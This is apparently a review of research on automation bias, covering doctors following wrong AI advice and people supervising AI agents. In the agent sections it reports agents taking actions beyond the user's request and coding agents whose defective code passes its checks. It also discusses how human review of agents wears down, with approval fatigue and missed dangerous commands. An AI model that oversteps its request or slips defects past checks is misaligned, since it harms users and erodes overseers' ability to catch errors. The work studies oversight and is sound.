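But a lack of untreated patients cannot explain the ratings of the useless drug. The physicians left about 19 of the 30 patients labelled less sensitive untreated, and these patients recovered as often as the treated ones. The physicians still gave the drug an average rating of 47. Some may have based their ratings on how often treated patients recovered, without considering how many would have recovered without the drug. This would fit the ratings for highly sensitive patients, which were close to 70 in both experiments.

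Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease or how the AI had been tested, and their training encourages them to respect established classifications. This defends their treatment decisions better than it defends their ratings of the drug, which they gave after seeing the outcomes.

The experiments also had no group that saw the same labels from another source, so they do not show that AI labels are especially persuasive. In an earlier study by the same researchers, labels not attributed to an AI misled internet users in much the same way. Physicians' attitudes towards AI had no significant effect on how often they gave the working drug.

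### Advice that arrives after the decision

In an emergency, a doctor may have to act before an AI system has enough information to advise. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* with 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other providers who treat injured children. In each of 12 simulated cases, participants heard a recording of about 90 seconds describing the patient. They had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion, brain surgery or other urgent treatment. The researchers analysed the decisions about transfusion and brain surgery.

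In three cases participants had no help, and in another three a display summarised the findings as they came up in the recording. In the remaining six, the display also recommended for or against each of the two treatments after the recording ended. A quarter of these recommendations were wrong, all of them in borderline cases.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendations as with no help (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). The summary alone made no significant difference. Neither form of help changed how long people took.

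The recommendation often came too late to affect the decision. In about a third of decisions (134 of 408), participants had answered and moved on to the next case before it appeared. In another 194, they had chosen an answer before it appeared and kept that answer. These two groups make up 80% of the decisions.

This makes the improvement hard to explain. Only 15 wrong answers became right after a correct recommendation appeared, less than 4% of the 408 decisions. Answers that participants had settled on before seeing the recommendation were 64% correct. Early answers in the cases with only a summary were 55% correct, although the displays were the same up to that point. Part of the gap arises because early mistakes that participants later corrected are not counted among the early answers, but adding those 15 mistakes back would lower the 64% only to about 61%. The rest may be chance or differences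 between cases, so the recommendations probably helped less than the odds ratio suggests.

Wrong recommendations did little damage, with only two answers changing from right to wrong after one appeared. The advice came after most participants had made up their minds, so it worked as a kind of cognitive forcing. Unlike the participants in the heart-sound study, they mostly kept their answers, possibly because the researchers told them only that the system could make mistakes and gave no accuracy figure. Twelve participants said they ignored the recommendations altogether.

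A designer who wants faster decisions would have to show the advice earlier, when the system has less information and is more likely to be wrong. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment on choosing medication in which people under time pressure decided faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the AI's advice before making their own decision. The participants were not medical experts, so it is uncertain whether trauma teams would benefit similarly.

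### Whether experience protects doctors

In an influential experiment published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast images, with suggestions the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, gives the results by level of experience.

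| Radiologists | Correct with right suggestions | Correct with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so experience mattered mainly when the suggestions were wrong. These figures don't include the doctors' accuracy without suggestions, so some of the drop may be due to harder images. A 2003 experiment did compare physicians with and without advice. According to *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020), physicians reading electrocardiograms were far less accurate with wrong computer advice than with no advice.

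*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a later study of brain scans, found an even sharper contrast between novices and experts. The AI sometimes marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, where there was none. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both with and without it. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, and the study had nine readers, so one unusually stubborn or trusting expert could have changed the result.

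More experienced pathologists also relied less on the AI's estimates. But experience made no difference in the heart-sound study, and experienced pilots in the cockpit simulations were more likely to miss problems that the automation had not reported. Experience may help most when doctors can recognise a wrong answer from the image.

### From planted errors to hospital practice

These experiments contain far more wrong advice than a hospital would accept from a system it used every day.

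| Task | Participants | Wrong advice | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart sounds | 48 | 20 of 40 recommendations | Planted |
| Tumour cells | 28 | Substantial errors on about half of the images | Working AI system |
| Trauma care | 35 | 3 of 12 recommendations | Planted |
| Mammograms | 27 | 12 of 50 suggestions | Planted |

As with the missing marks on mammograms, the results show how doctors respond to an AI's errors, but they don't measure how many patients those errors harm. Even the pathology system, which made the errors itself, was analysing images from collections it had not been trained on.

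A heart-sound system is also unlikely to fail by being wrong every time. With two possible answers, a system that had lost all its ability would still be right about half the time. The 50% block is therefore a better model of a broken system than the last block, in which the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording. Participants did worse than unaided people in the 50% block too, so the main conclusion does not depend on the last 10 recordings.

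Doctors in practice have information that these participants lacked. When they assess a heart murmur, they can also examine the patient or order an ultrasound, which gives them more chances to discover that the AI is wrong. But they also have more distractions, and months of good advice may have made them complacent. Nobody can tell from these studies whether the extra information outweighs the distractions and complacency.

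Trials with real patients are better evidence of the overall effect. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* cites an analysis of 43 clinical trials, which concluded that doctors find more polyps when an AI assists them during a colonoscopy. The analysis counts polyps found, so it does not show how often doctors overlook a polyp that the AI has not marked. Computer marks caused this kind of error on mammograms. Doctors can also look directly at a suspected polyp, so this advice is easier to check than an AI's assessment of a heart sound.

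Doctors can also lose accuracy by rejecting good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes research in which physicians often dismissed correct suggestions in favour of their first impressions. Training that only warns them about automation bias could make this worse.

According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve an AI's output. Participants in the studies corrected some of the wrong advice, which supports review as a way to catch some errors in individual cases. The studies give little reason to expect clinicians to notice that a system has deteriorated.

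Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed to do that. If a system's accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a doctor who used it for 50 patients would encounter about 5 errors instead of 2, and might not learn of them for months. A hospital with 5,000 cases would have about 500 errors instead of 200, an increase that would be easy to notice if someone compared the AI's answers with the final diagnoses.

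## People who approve the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that completes a task by taking actions such as editing files, booking flights or sending emails. Many agents first show a person a plan or a single action, which the person can approve, edit or refuse. This arrangement is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A doctor who accepts bad advice may notice the mistake while carrying out the treatment, but an agent carries out the approved action itself.

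The person may get dozens of requests in an hour, nearly all of them harmless, so careless approval seldom has consequences. The agent also writes the requests. Skitka's participants could compare the aid with separate gauges, but someone checking an agent may have to open the files it changed or work out what a command does. It is also often unclear whether a request should be approved. An agent that books a hotel might also email the dates to the user's colleagues without being asked, which would please some users. An experimenter has to decide whether approving that email counts as a mistake.

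### Editing the plan or supervising the work

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 online participants used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan, then turned each step into an action. Some participants could edit the plan, some could supervise the actions and correct or replace them, some could do both, and some could do neither. The table shows how often the final result was correct in three of the tasks and overall.

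| Task | Neither | Supervised only | Edited only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Change an alarm (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Plan a trip (correct plan, frequent errors in carrying it out) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The currency plan combined two transactions in one step, so the agent carried out only one of them. Participants could fix this by splitting the step, but about nine in ten of those able to edit the plan still got a wrong result. On the trip task, the agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request, and supervision helped some people correct the choice. The alarm plan needed no changes, and people who could edit it made the results worse. In terms of the earlier equation, involvement raised a0 on some tasks and lowered a1 on others. The overall differences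 between the groups were not significant.

Between 79% and 97% of the people who could not edit the three flawed plans trusted them. He and colleagues suggest that the plans looked plausible enough to mislead people. This explanation is convincing for the currency exchange, where at least 80% trusted a plan that never worked without editing. It is less convincing for a credit card payment with a flawed plan, because the agent completed it correctly 78% of the time without help. The researchers had asked whether carrying out the plan could give a correct outcome, so saying yes was reasonable for that payment, but they scored it as misplaced trust.

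The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than the models in current agents, and half of the plans had flaws. With a better agent, people would have fewer errors to fix but could still make good plans worse.

### Code that passes its checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied a more recent use of agents, writing software. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it had an error that made an automatic check fail. In the other two, the code passed the checks but had a silent defect that broke one of the requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

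The reviewers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed it, so asking them how sure they were would not have revealed the missed defects. Asking how thoroughly they had checked was more useful, as that rating averaged 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it.

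People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This does not prove that slowing people down would help, because fixing a defect also takes time.

People may be more careful after a visible failure, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the task immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between (p = 0.046). Only six people contributed to the second figure, so this is weak evidence that vigilance fades so quickly. In the life-support simulation, however, operators who saw an early failure checked more thoroughly for the rest of the session.

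After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but people may also have needed to see the consequences of their approvals. The study had no group that wrote the code unaided, so it does not show whether the programs were better or worse than people would have produced alone.

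### Actions nobody asked for

Asking people to set rules in advance might reduce the number of requests they have to answer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested such rules with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model reviewed the actions. The third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

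The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9. But the share of unrequested actions blocked by people with rules was 20.1 percentage points lower than the share blocked by people who judged every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points lower than the share blocked by the automated reviewer. The people with rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they made most decisions only when the agent made a request. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 when asked.

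Automatic permission therefore explains only a small part of the difference. People with rules answered fewer requests, yet they approved more of the unrequested actions. Thinking about categories such as "sending" may have drawn their attention to the type of action and away from whether they had asked for it. The experiment cannot test this, because the three designs differed in several ways. Some participants may also have approved an extra action because they wanted it, so some of these approvals may not have been errors.

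### What an approval rate can show

Developers can count how often real users approve requests, which gives them far more data than an experiment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of requests, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the acceptance rate at 97% and reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with approval switched off. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users give it more freedom.

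These figures are usage data, not experimental results. Anthropic published them to explain why it was replacing approval requests with automated review, so it has an interest in how people read them.

An approval rate does not measure automation bias, because it combines decisions about harmless and harmful requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful. The table compares three hypothetical reviewers.

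| Reviewer | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 60 | 93% |
| Refuses at random | 0.7 on average | 69.3 on average | 93% |
| Perfect | 10 | 0 | 99% |

The first two reviewers have the same approval rate, but one stops all ten harmful requests and the other has a 48% chance of approving them all. The perfect reviewer approves the most requests. A high approval rate does not prove that any harmful requests were approved unless there were more harmful requests than refusals. If 5% of requests were harmful, a reviewer who approved 97% of requests must have approved at least 40% of the harmful ones. Anthropic's usage figures do not include the share of requests that were harmful.

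The rise from 93% to 97% is equally ambiguous, because users may have become less attentive or the agent may have made fewer bad requests. Switching approval off is not always careless either, since a user may do it in an isolated copy of a project, where mistakes do little damage.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of requests for permission, and concludes that people scrutinise plans more. This may be right, but a plan also contains more choices to disagree with, and users can reject one simply to ask for changes. Even if people do scrutinise plans more, the alarm task shows that they do not always improve them.

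### One dangerous command among many requests

In a study of 1,053 paid testers using a coding agent in a test environment, Anthropic measured whether reviewers notice harmful requests. It replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, so that each tester saw a request known to be harmful. The command would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

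Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with approval fatigue. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared. If it didn't, people who clicked through requests quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 before seeing a dangerous one, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue.

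The test is much better evidence of inattention than the 97% approval rate, although it also comes from a company with an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to worry about damage. Anthropic does not report how often they refused harmless commands, so it is unclear how well they could tell harmful commands from harmless ones.

In Yan's experiment, people who judged every action blocked about 6 percentage points more of the unrequested actions than the automated reviewer did. The figures imply that they blocked about 60%. They faced 7 unrequested actions among 18, whereas each of Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command in a whole session. They also judged everyday actions, such as spending money, rather than computer commands. Either difference could have made the bad requests easier to spot, so neither refusal rate is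 a good estimate for other agents. Anthropic warned in its earlier article that automated review does not replace careful human review where mistakes could damage important systems.

### Whether supervising agents weakens oversight

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents make people worse at supervising them. Agents produce more plans, commands and explanations than a person can read, and interrupt with frequent requests for approval, so people take shortcuts. People also do less of the work themselves and lose the skills and awareness they need to notice errors. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called this problem an irony of automation because a more capable system leaves its operator less prepared for the rare cases when it fails.

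*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) provides direct evidence that people take shortcuts. It describes developers who find an agent's code hard to review and treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. Dissanayake's participants missed most of the defects that such tests did not reveal. Anthropic's test suggests that attention also declines within a session, although the doubt about timing applies here too.

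The claim that people lose skills has weaker support. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on other kinds of automation, an experiment that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and developers' own accounts of losing concentration. None of this measures whether the same people become worse at supervising agents over months of use. Skill did matter in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, where beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. But people who reported using agents more did not fix fewer defects, which is some evidence against rapid skill loss, though a small study that compares different people at one time could easily miss it.

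Mitchell and colleagues also describe what they call a "potential" feedback loop. Developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which would make errors even harder to notice. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people prefer and trust models that agree with them, so approval can reward the wrong qualities. That supports one step of the argument, but they present no case in which approvals from tired reviewers made an agent harder to supervise.

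Supervising agents can still help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites research in which collaboration between people and agents improved performance, and supervision helped with the trip in the 2025 experiment. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to take the reviewer's attention into account, for example by grouping related actions into one review and using automatic checks where no judgment is needed. They suggest that organisations rotate reviewers and have them regularly do the work without an agent. They also propose that reviewers record their own decision before seeing the agent's, but this is a form of cognitive forcing, which did not help participants in the heart-sound study.

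They also propose planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them. Unlike an approval rate, this would measure missed errors directly, and repeating it over months could show whether reviewers get worse at catching errors. But the authors acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and employers could use the results to judge staff. Reviewers might then learn to look for the kinds of error their employer plants and miss others.

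## How the experiments are designed and why their results differ

Planting known errors in the advice is one of many design choices that affect how much automation bias researchers find. In a simulated cockpit, people followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions. In a recent fact-checking experiment, people would have been more accurate if they had followed the AI more often. These results can both be right because the researchers gave people different advice and evidence and measured different things.

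Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran the fact-checking experiment, in which people judged whether statements were true. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked people whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. The table compares these two experiments with nine earlier ones. For shortlists, reliability means coverage, and a dash means there is no comparable figure.

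| Task | Participants | Form of help | Reliability | Options | Compared with | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated flight (Skitka and colleagues) | 80 students | Recommendation | 88% | A few buttons | No aid | 89% with aid, 84% without | – |
| Noisy photographs (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez) | 2,751 online workers | Restricted set | Varied | 16 labels | Advisory set | Higher with the restricted set | – |
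| Wildfire game (Straitouri and colleagues) | 1,600 online workers | Restricted set | Unknown | Burning tiles | No aid, agent alone | Reward 30% better than people alone, 2% better than agent | – |
| Emotions in comments (Cresswell and colleagues) | 150 | Advisory set of varying length | 92% | 10 labels | Three labels, no list | 59%, against 55% with three labels | No clear difference |
| Photographs (Zhang and colleagues) | 600 | One label, ten labels or a conformal list | Varied | 1,000 labels | No aid | 63% to 66% with aid, 41% without | Slightly longer with lists |
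| Chess (Poulidis and colleagues) | About 300 players | Named move or alert | Very high | All legal moves | No help | Better with both, most with the named move | Shorter with a named move, longer with an alert |
| Meals (Buçinca and colleagues) | 199 | Recommendation, with or without cognitive forcing | 75% | Ingredients | No AI | 56% to 57% with AI, 42% without | – |
| Heart sounds (Schlicker and colleagues) | 48 doctors and students | Recommendation | Fell from 90% to 0% | 2 | Advice before or after own judgment | Fell from 81% to 58% | – |
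| Trauma care (Mastrianni and colleagues) | 35 | Summary and recommendation | 75% | 2 per treatment | No help, summary only | Odds of a right decision 1.8 times as high as with no help | No difference |
| Word puzzles (Benk and Miller) | 290 | Recommendation, or tools for exploring the evidence | 70% | 2 | No AI | No significant difference | 29 seconds with a recommendation, 49 with tools |
| Fact-checking (Agarwal and colleagues) | 2,000 | AI's probability | 73% | 2 | No AI | 72% with AI, 69% without | 45 seconds with AI, 48 without |

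The results in this table are not a sound basis for ranking the forms of help, because the tasks differed. Restricted sets were tested on image labelling and a game, while most of the recommendations were tested on tasks with only two possible answers. The aids also differed in how much better they performed than unaided people, which affects how much any form of help can add.

### Different groups or the same people

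Experimenters can give each form of help to a different group (a between-subjects design) or give every participant all of them in turn (a within-subjects design). A within-subjects design compares people with themselves, which removes much of the noise from differences in skill. Agarwal and colleagues used this design, with eight statements per person under each of five arrangements, in random order.

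When each person tries several arrangements, one can affect how they behave in the next. Operators in the life-support simulation who saw an early failure checked more thoroughly afterwards, so people who use an unreliable aid first might be unusually suspicious of a reliable one. Randomizing the order spreads this effect across the arrangements but does not remove it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis as a between-subjects comparison, using only each person's first arrangement, and reached the same conclusions.

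The pathologists who estimated tumour cells all worked alone first, so their data do not allow this check.

### Judging before the advice or with it

Most working aids show their advice from the start. An experimenter who does the same can calculate the commission rate:

commission rate = wrong-advice trials on which the person gives the aid's wrong answer / all wrong-advice trials

Some people who give the aid's wrong answer would have made the same mistake without it. In a yes-or-no task, someone who gets 75% of cases right alone will match the aid's wrong answers 25% of the time if their errors are unrelated to the aid's. Researchers therefore need to compare the commission rate with the error rate of people who judge the same cases without the aid.

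If people answer once before the advice and again after it, the experimenter can see which answers changed. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, classify decisions by whether the first judgment, the AI's output and the final decision were each right. A stricter measure of automation bias follows from this:

overturn rate = correct first judgments that the person gives up after wrong advice / all correct first judgments followed by wrong advice

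In this invented example, a person makes 100 yes-or-no decisions:

| First judgment | AI | Final decision | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 70 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 3 |

Two studies could observe identical behaviour and report different figures, one an overturn rate of 40% (4 out of 10) and the other a commission rate of 54% (7 out of 13). The commission rate is higher because it includes the three cases in which the person was wrong from the start.

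The example also shows complementarity, meaning that the person and the AI do better together than either does alone, despite the bias. The person is right 80 times alone, the AI 87 times, and the two together 88 times, because the person corrects 6 of the AI's errors and rejects 5 of its right answers. Campagner and colleagues conclude that people and AI can do better together even with automation bias, provided that they tend to make different errors.

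Asking participants for a first answer may also change the behaviour under study, because it is a form of cognitive forcing. It suits studies of recommendations better than studies of shortlists or highlighting, because once participants have searched all the options, researchers can no longer observe how a shortlist would have guided the search.

### The same accuracy with different mistakes

Two people can be equally accurate but make different kinds of mistake. Signal detection theory separates how well people tell two kinds of case apart from how much evidence they need before saying yes. Let H be the hit rate, which is how often they say yes when the target is there, and F the false alarm rate, which is how often they say yes when it is not. Then

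d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so Z(50%) is 0, Z(90%) is 1.28 and Z(10%) is −1.28. Sensitivity, d′, is higher when people are better at telling the cases apart. The criterion, c, is positive when people are reluctant to say yes and negative when they say it readily.

Suppose that two radiologists each read 100 scans, 50 of which show a tumour:

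| Radiologist | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Tumours missed | False alarms | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to say yes | 70% | 10% | 15 | 5 | 80% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Ready to say yes | 90% | 30% | 5 | 15 | 80% | 1.81 | −0.38 |

A hospital that compared only their accuracy would consider them interchangeable, although one misses three times as many tumours.

Benk and Miller used these measures to look for an effect of AI advice that would not show up in accuracy. Their 290 participants did 10 puzzles with feedback and then 10 without. One group had no AI. Three groups got a yes-or-no recommendation, one on its own, one with an explanation and one with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group got the tools but no recommendation.

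The groups differed significantly in their criterion, but not in accuracy or sensitivity. The criterion was 0.19 lower with a recommendation alone than with no AI, 0.34 lower with an explanation added and 0.21 lower with the tools added. This means people with recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was there, which Benk and Miller call a "hidden bias".

It is less clear whether the shift made people's decisions worse. The researchers' model estimates the starting criterion at 1.16, which means that people were very reluctant to say yes. The recommendations moved them towards zero, which is the best criterion if themes are present half the time and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The shift may not reflect a general change in people's standard of evidence, because people who say yes too rarely will say it more often if they follow an aid that says it more often than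 they do. The researchers could test this by calculating the criterion separately for puzzles where the AI recommended yes and puzzles where it recommended no.

The group with tools but no recommendation did not differ significantly from the group without AI (p = 0.137). Benk and Miller take this to mean that the tools did not change people's standards. However, the estimated shift was −0.09, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.21 to 0.03. That interval includes the shift they found for a simple recommendation.

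They also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because knowledge of the task improved sensitivity but did not affect the criterion. The participants were all members of the public, so this is weak evidence about professionals. Testing the claim would require comparing how far the advice shifted the decisions of people with more and less knowledge.

### Too few wrong-advice trials

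Reliable aids rarely give wrong advice, so experiments collect little data on the trials that matter most for automation bias. If each participant does 40 trials with an aid that is right 90% of the time, each meets only 4 wrong-advice trials. A hundred people then provide 400. If they follow the wrong advice half the time, the standard error of that rate is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points

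Comparing two such groups raises the standard error to about 3.5 points. The experiment would then have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference and would probably miss a smaller one.

This is optimistic because it treats the 400 decisions as independent. Some people follow almost all advice and others hardly any, so four decisions by one person provide less information than four decisions by different people. This clustering multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of trials per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's decisions. If m is 4 and ρ is 0.3, the standard error for one group rises from 2.5 to 3.4 points, and the smallest difference that the experiment can reliably detect rises from 10 points to about 14.

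Recruiting more people therefore reduces the standard error more than giving the same people more trials. Doubling the number of people reduces it from 3.4 points to 2.4, while doubling the trials per person only reduces it to 3.1. With an aid that is right 99% of the time, the same 100 people would see wrong advice in about 40 trials in total, and the standard error would be about 8 points even before accounting for clustering.

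Experimenters can get more trials with wrong advice by making the aid less reliable, but people then check it more. Anthropic instead planted one dangerous command in each of 1,053 testers' sessions, which keeps failures rare but requires many participants. Agarwal and colleagues needed 2,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.4 points in overall accuracy.

### Planted errors, feedback and pay

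Researchers who plant errors can control how many each person sees and make sure that the evidence exposes them. But errors planted at random fall on easy cases as often as on hard ones, so people may find them easier to catch than a working system's mistakes. The system's own errors avoid this problem, but there may be too few of them, or they may occur on cases where the right answer is uncertain. When Agarwal and colleagues reviewed 50 of their fact-checking statements, they disagreed with the official answer on three and could not settle another three.

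Benk and Miller used answers generated by GPT-4 but set the share of correct ones at 70%. This made the mistakes more realistic while still controlling how many there were.

Feedback affects whether people can learn how reliable the aid is. The fact-checkers saw the right answer after every statement, but the doctors judging heart sounds never did. Many supervisors get feedback late or not at all, so an experiment with instant feedback may underestimate how long they would take to notice a bad aid.

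Results also depend on what researchers tell participants beforehand. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, 93% of participants who had read that the AI could make errors reported afterward that they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of the others. The two groups' estimates of how often it erred did not differ significantly.

Pay can affect how hard people check. The fact-checkers earned 35 cents for each correct classification and could win another $20, with better odds if their probability estimates were more accurate. Even with these incentives, they saved effort by spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was completely unsure. When pay does not depend on accuracy, people have even less reason to check, so an experiment may exaggerate how often they would accept wrong advice at work.

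### The same advice from a person or an AI

People may follow wrong advice because it comes from a machine or because they tend to follow advice from anyone. To separate these explanations, researchers give everyone the same advice but tell some people that it came from an AI and others that it came from a person.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, used this design with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated members of the public from an earlier survey in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers also varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively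 tested.

On the easier trials with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. These percentages include trials on which the advice was right. Commission rates, which count only trials with wrong advice, were about 18% for the public and 8% for the cadets after the researchers adjusted for people's backgrounds.

Labeling the adviser as AI made little difference. Cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time after AI advice and 6.1% after human advice, and the difference between AI and human advice was not significant for either cadets or the matched public sample. Cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested. The gap between cadets and the public may therefore reflect how they treat advice in general rather than AI in particular.

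Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI made the cadets more discerning, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. Skill at the task could also explain the difference. In the practice round, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public only 52%, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by switching answers. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five trials measure skill only roughly. The public survey also took place three years before the cadet survey, in 2022, when fewer people had used AI tools.

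The same paper reports "algorithm aversion", defined as rejecting correct advice, in about 45% of trials in both groups. This is poor evidence that people distrusted the AI, because the count probably includes people whose first answer was already correct and who had no reason to switch. If half the advice was correct, as the design intended, the figure would otherwise mean that people rejected about 90% of the correct advice, which seems unlikely.

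Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, found that the label can matter, at least for some errors. They gave each of 1,339 Greek teachers one piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10 and asked what mark the work deserved. A label attributed the 5 to either a colleague or an AI. A list showed which of the five parts of the answer were correct, so teachers could work out that the fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other.

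| Suggested mark of 5 | Average distance from the fair mark, colleague's label | Average distance, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought an AI had given it. When it was too lenient, the AI label made no significant difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. In a combined analysis, though, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

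The label explains only a small part of the teachers' errors. Even when the harsh mark came from a colleague, the teachers' own marks were almost 1.4 points off on average. A group that saw no suggested mark would have shown how much of this error came from the suggestion and how much from ordinary disagreement about marking.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let harsh AI marks stand because they saw the AI as competent. But on average, the teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. They also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying their choice.

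### When people and AI beat the better of the two

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses were in decision-making tasks, while results were better in tasks that involved creating content. Combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better.

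Comparing the combination of people and AI with whichever scored higher alone is slightly unfair to the combination. If people and the AI are about equally good, one will score higher by chance in any given experiment, and that luck raises the standard the combination has to meet. The average also covers many ways of combining people and AI, so it does not show that all of them fail.

Later work helps to explain why the gains are rare. If a person and an AI are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 4 cases out of 100, so the person could in principle reach 96% by picking the correct answer whenever they disagree. If they find the same cases hard and are both wrong in 15 out of 100, the limit is 85%.

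Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that people's errors and language models' errors overlap in forecasting and social science tasks. Telling the models to focus on factors others might have missed reduced the overlap but did not reliably remove it.

They also prove that overlap matters more when people do not know how good the AI is. If people know exactly how the AI's predictions relate to the truth, they can benefit from any new information the predictions contain. If they know only that the AI is somewhat informative, they can still be sure of benefiting when its errors tend to be opposite to their own. When the errors overlap, they can be sure of benefiting only if the AI is better or they are less accurate themselves.

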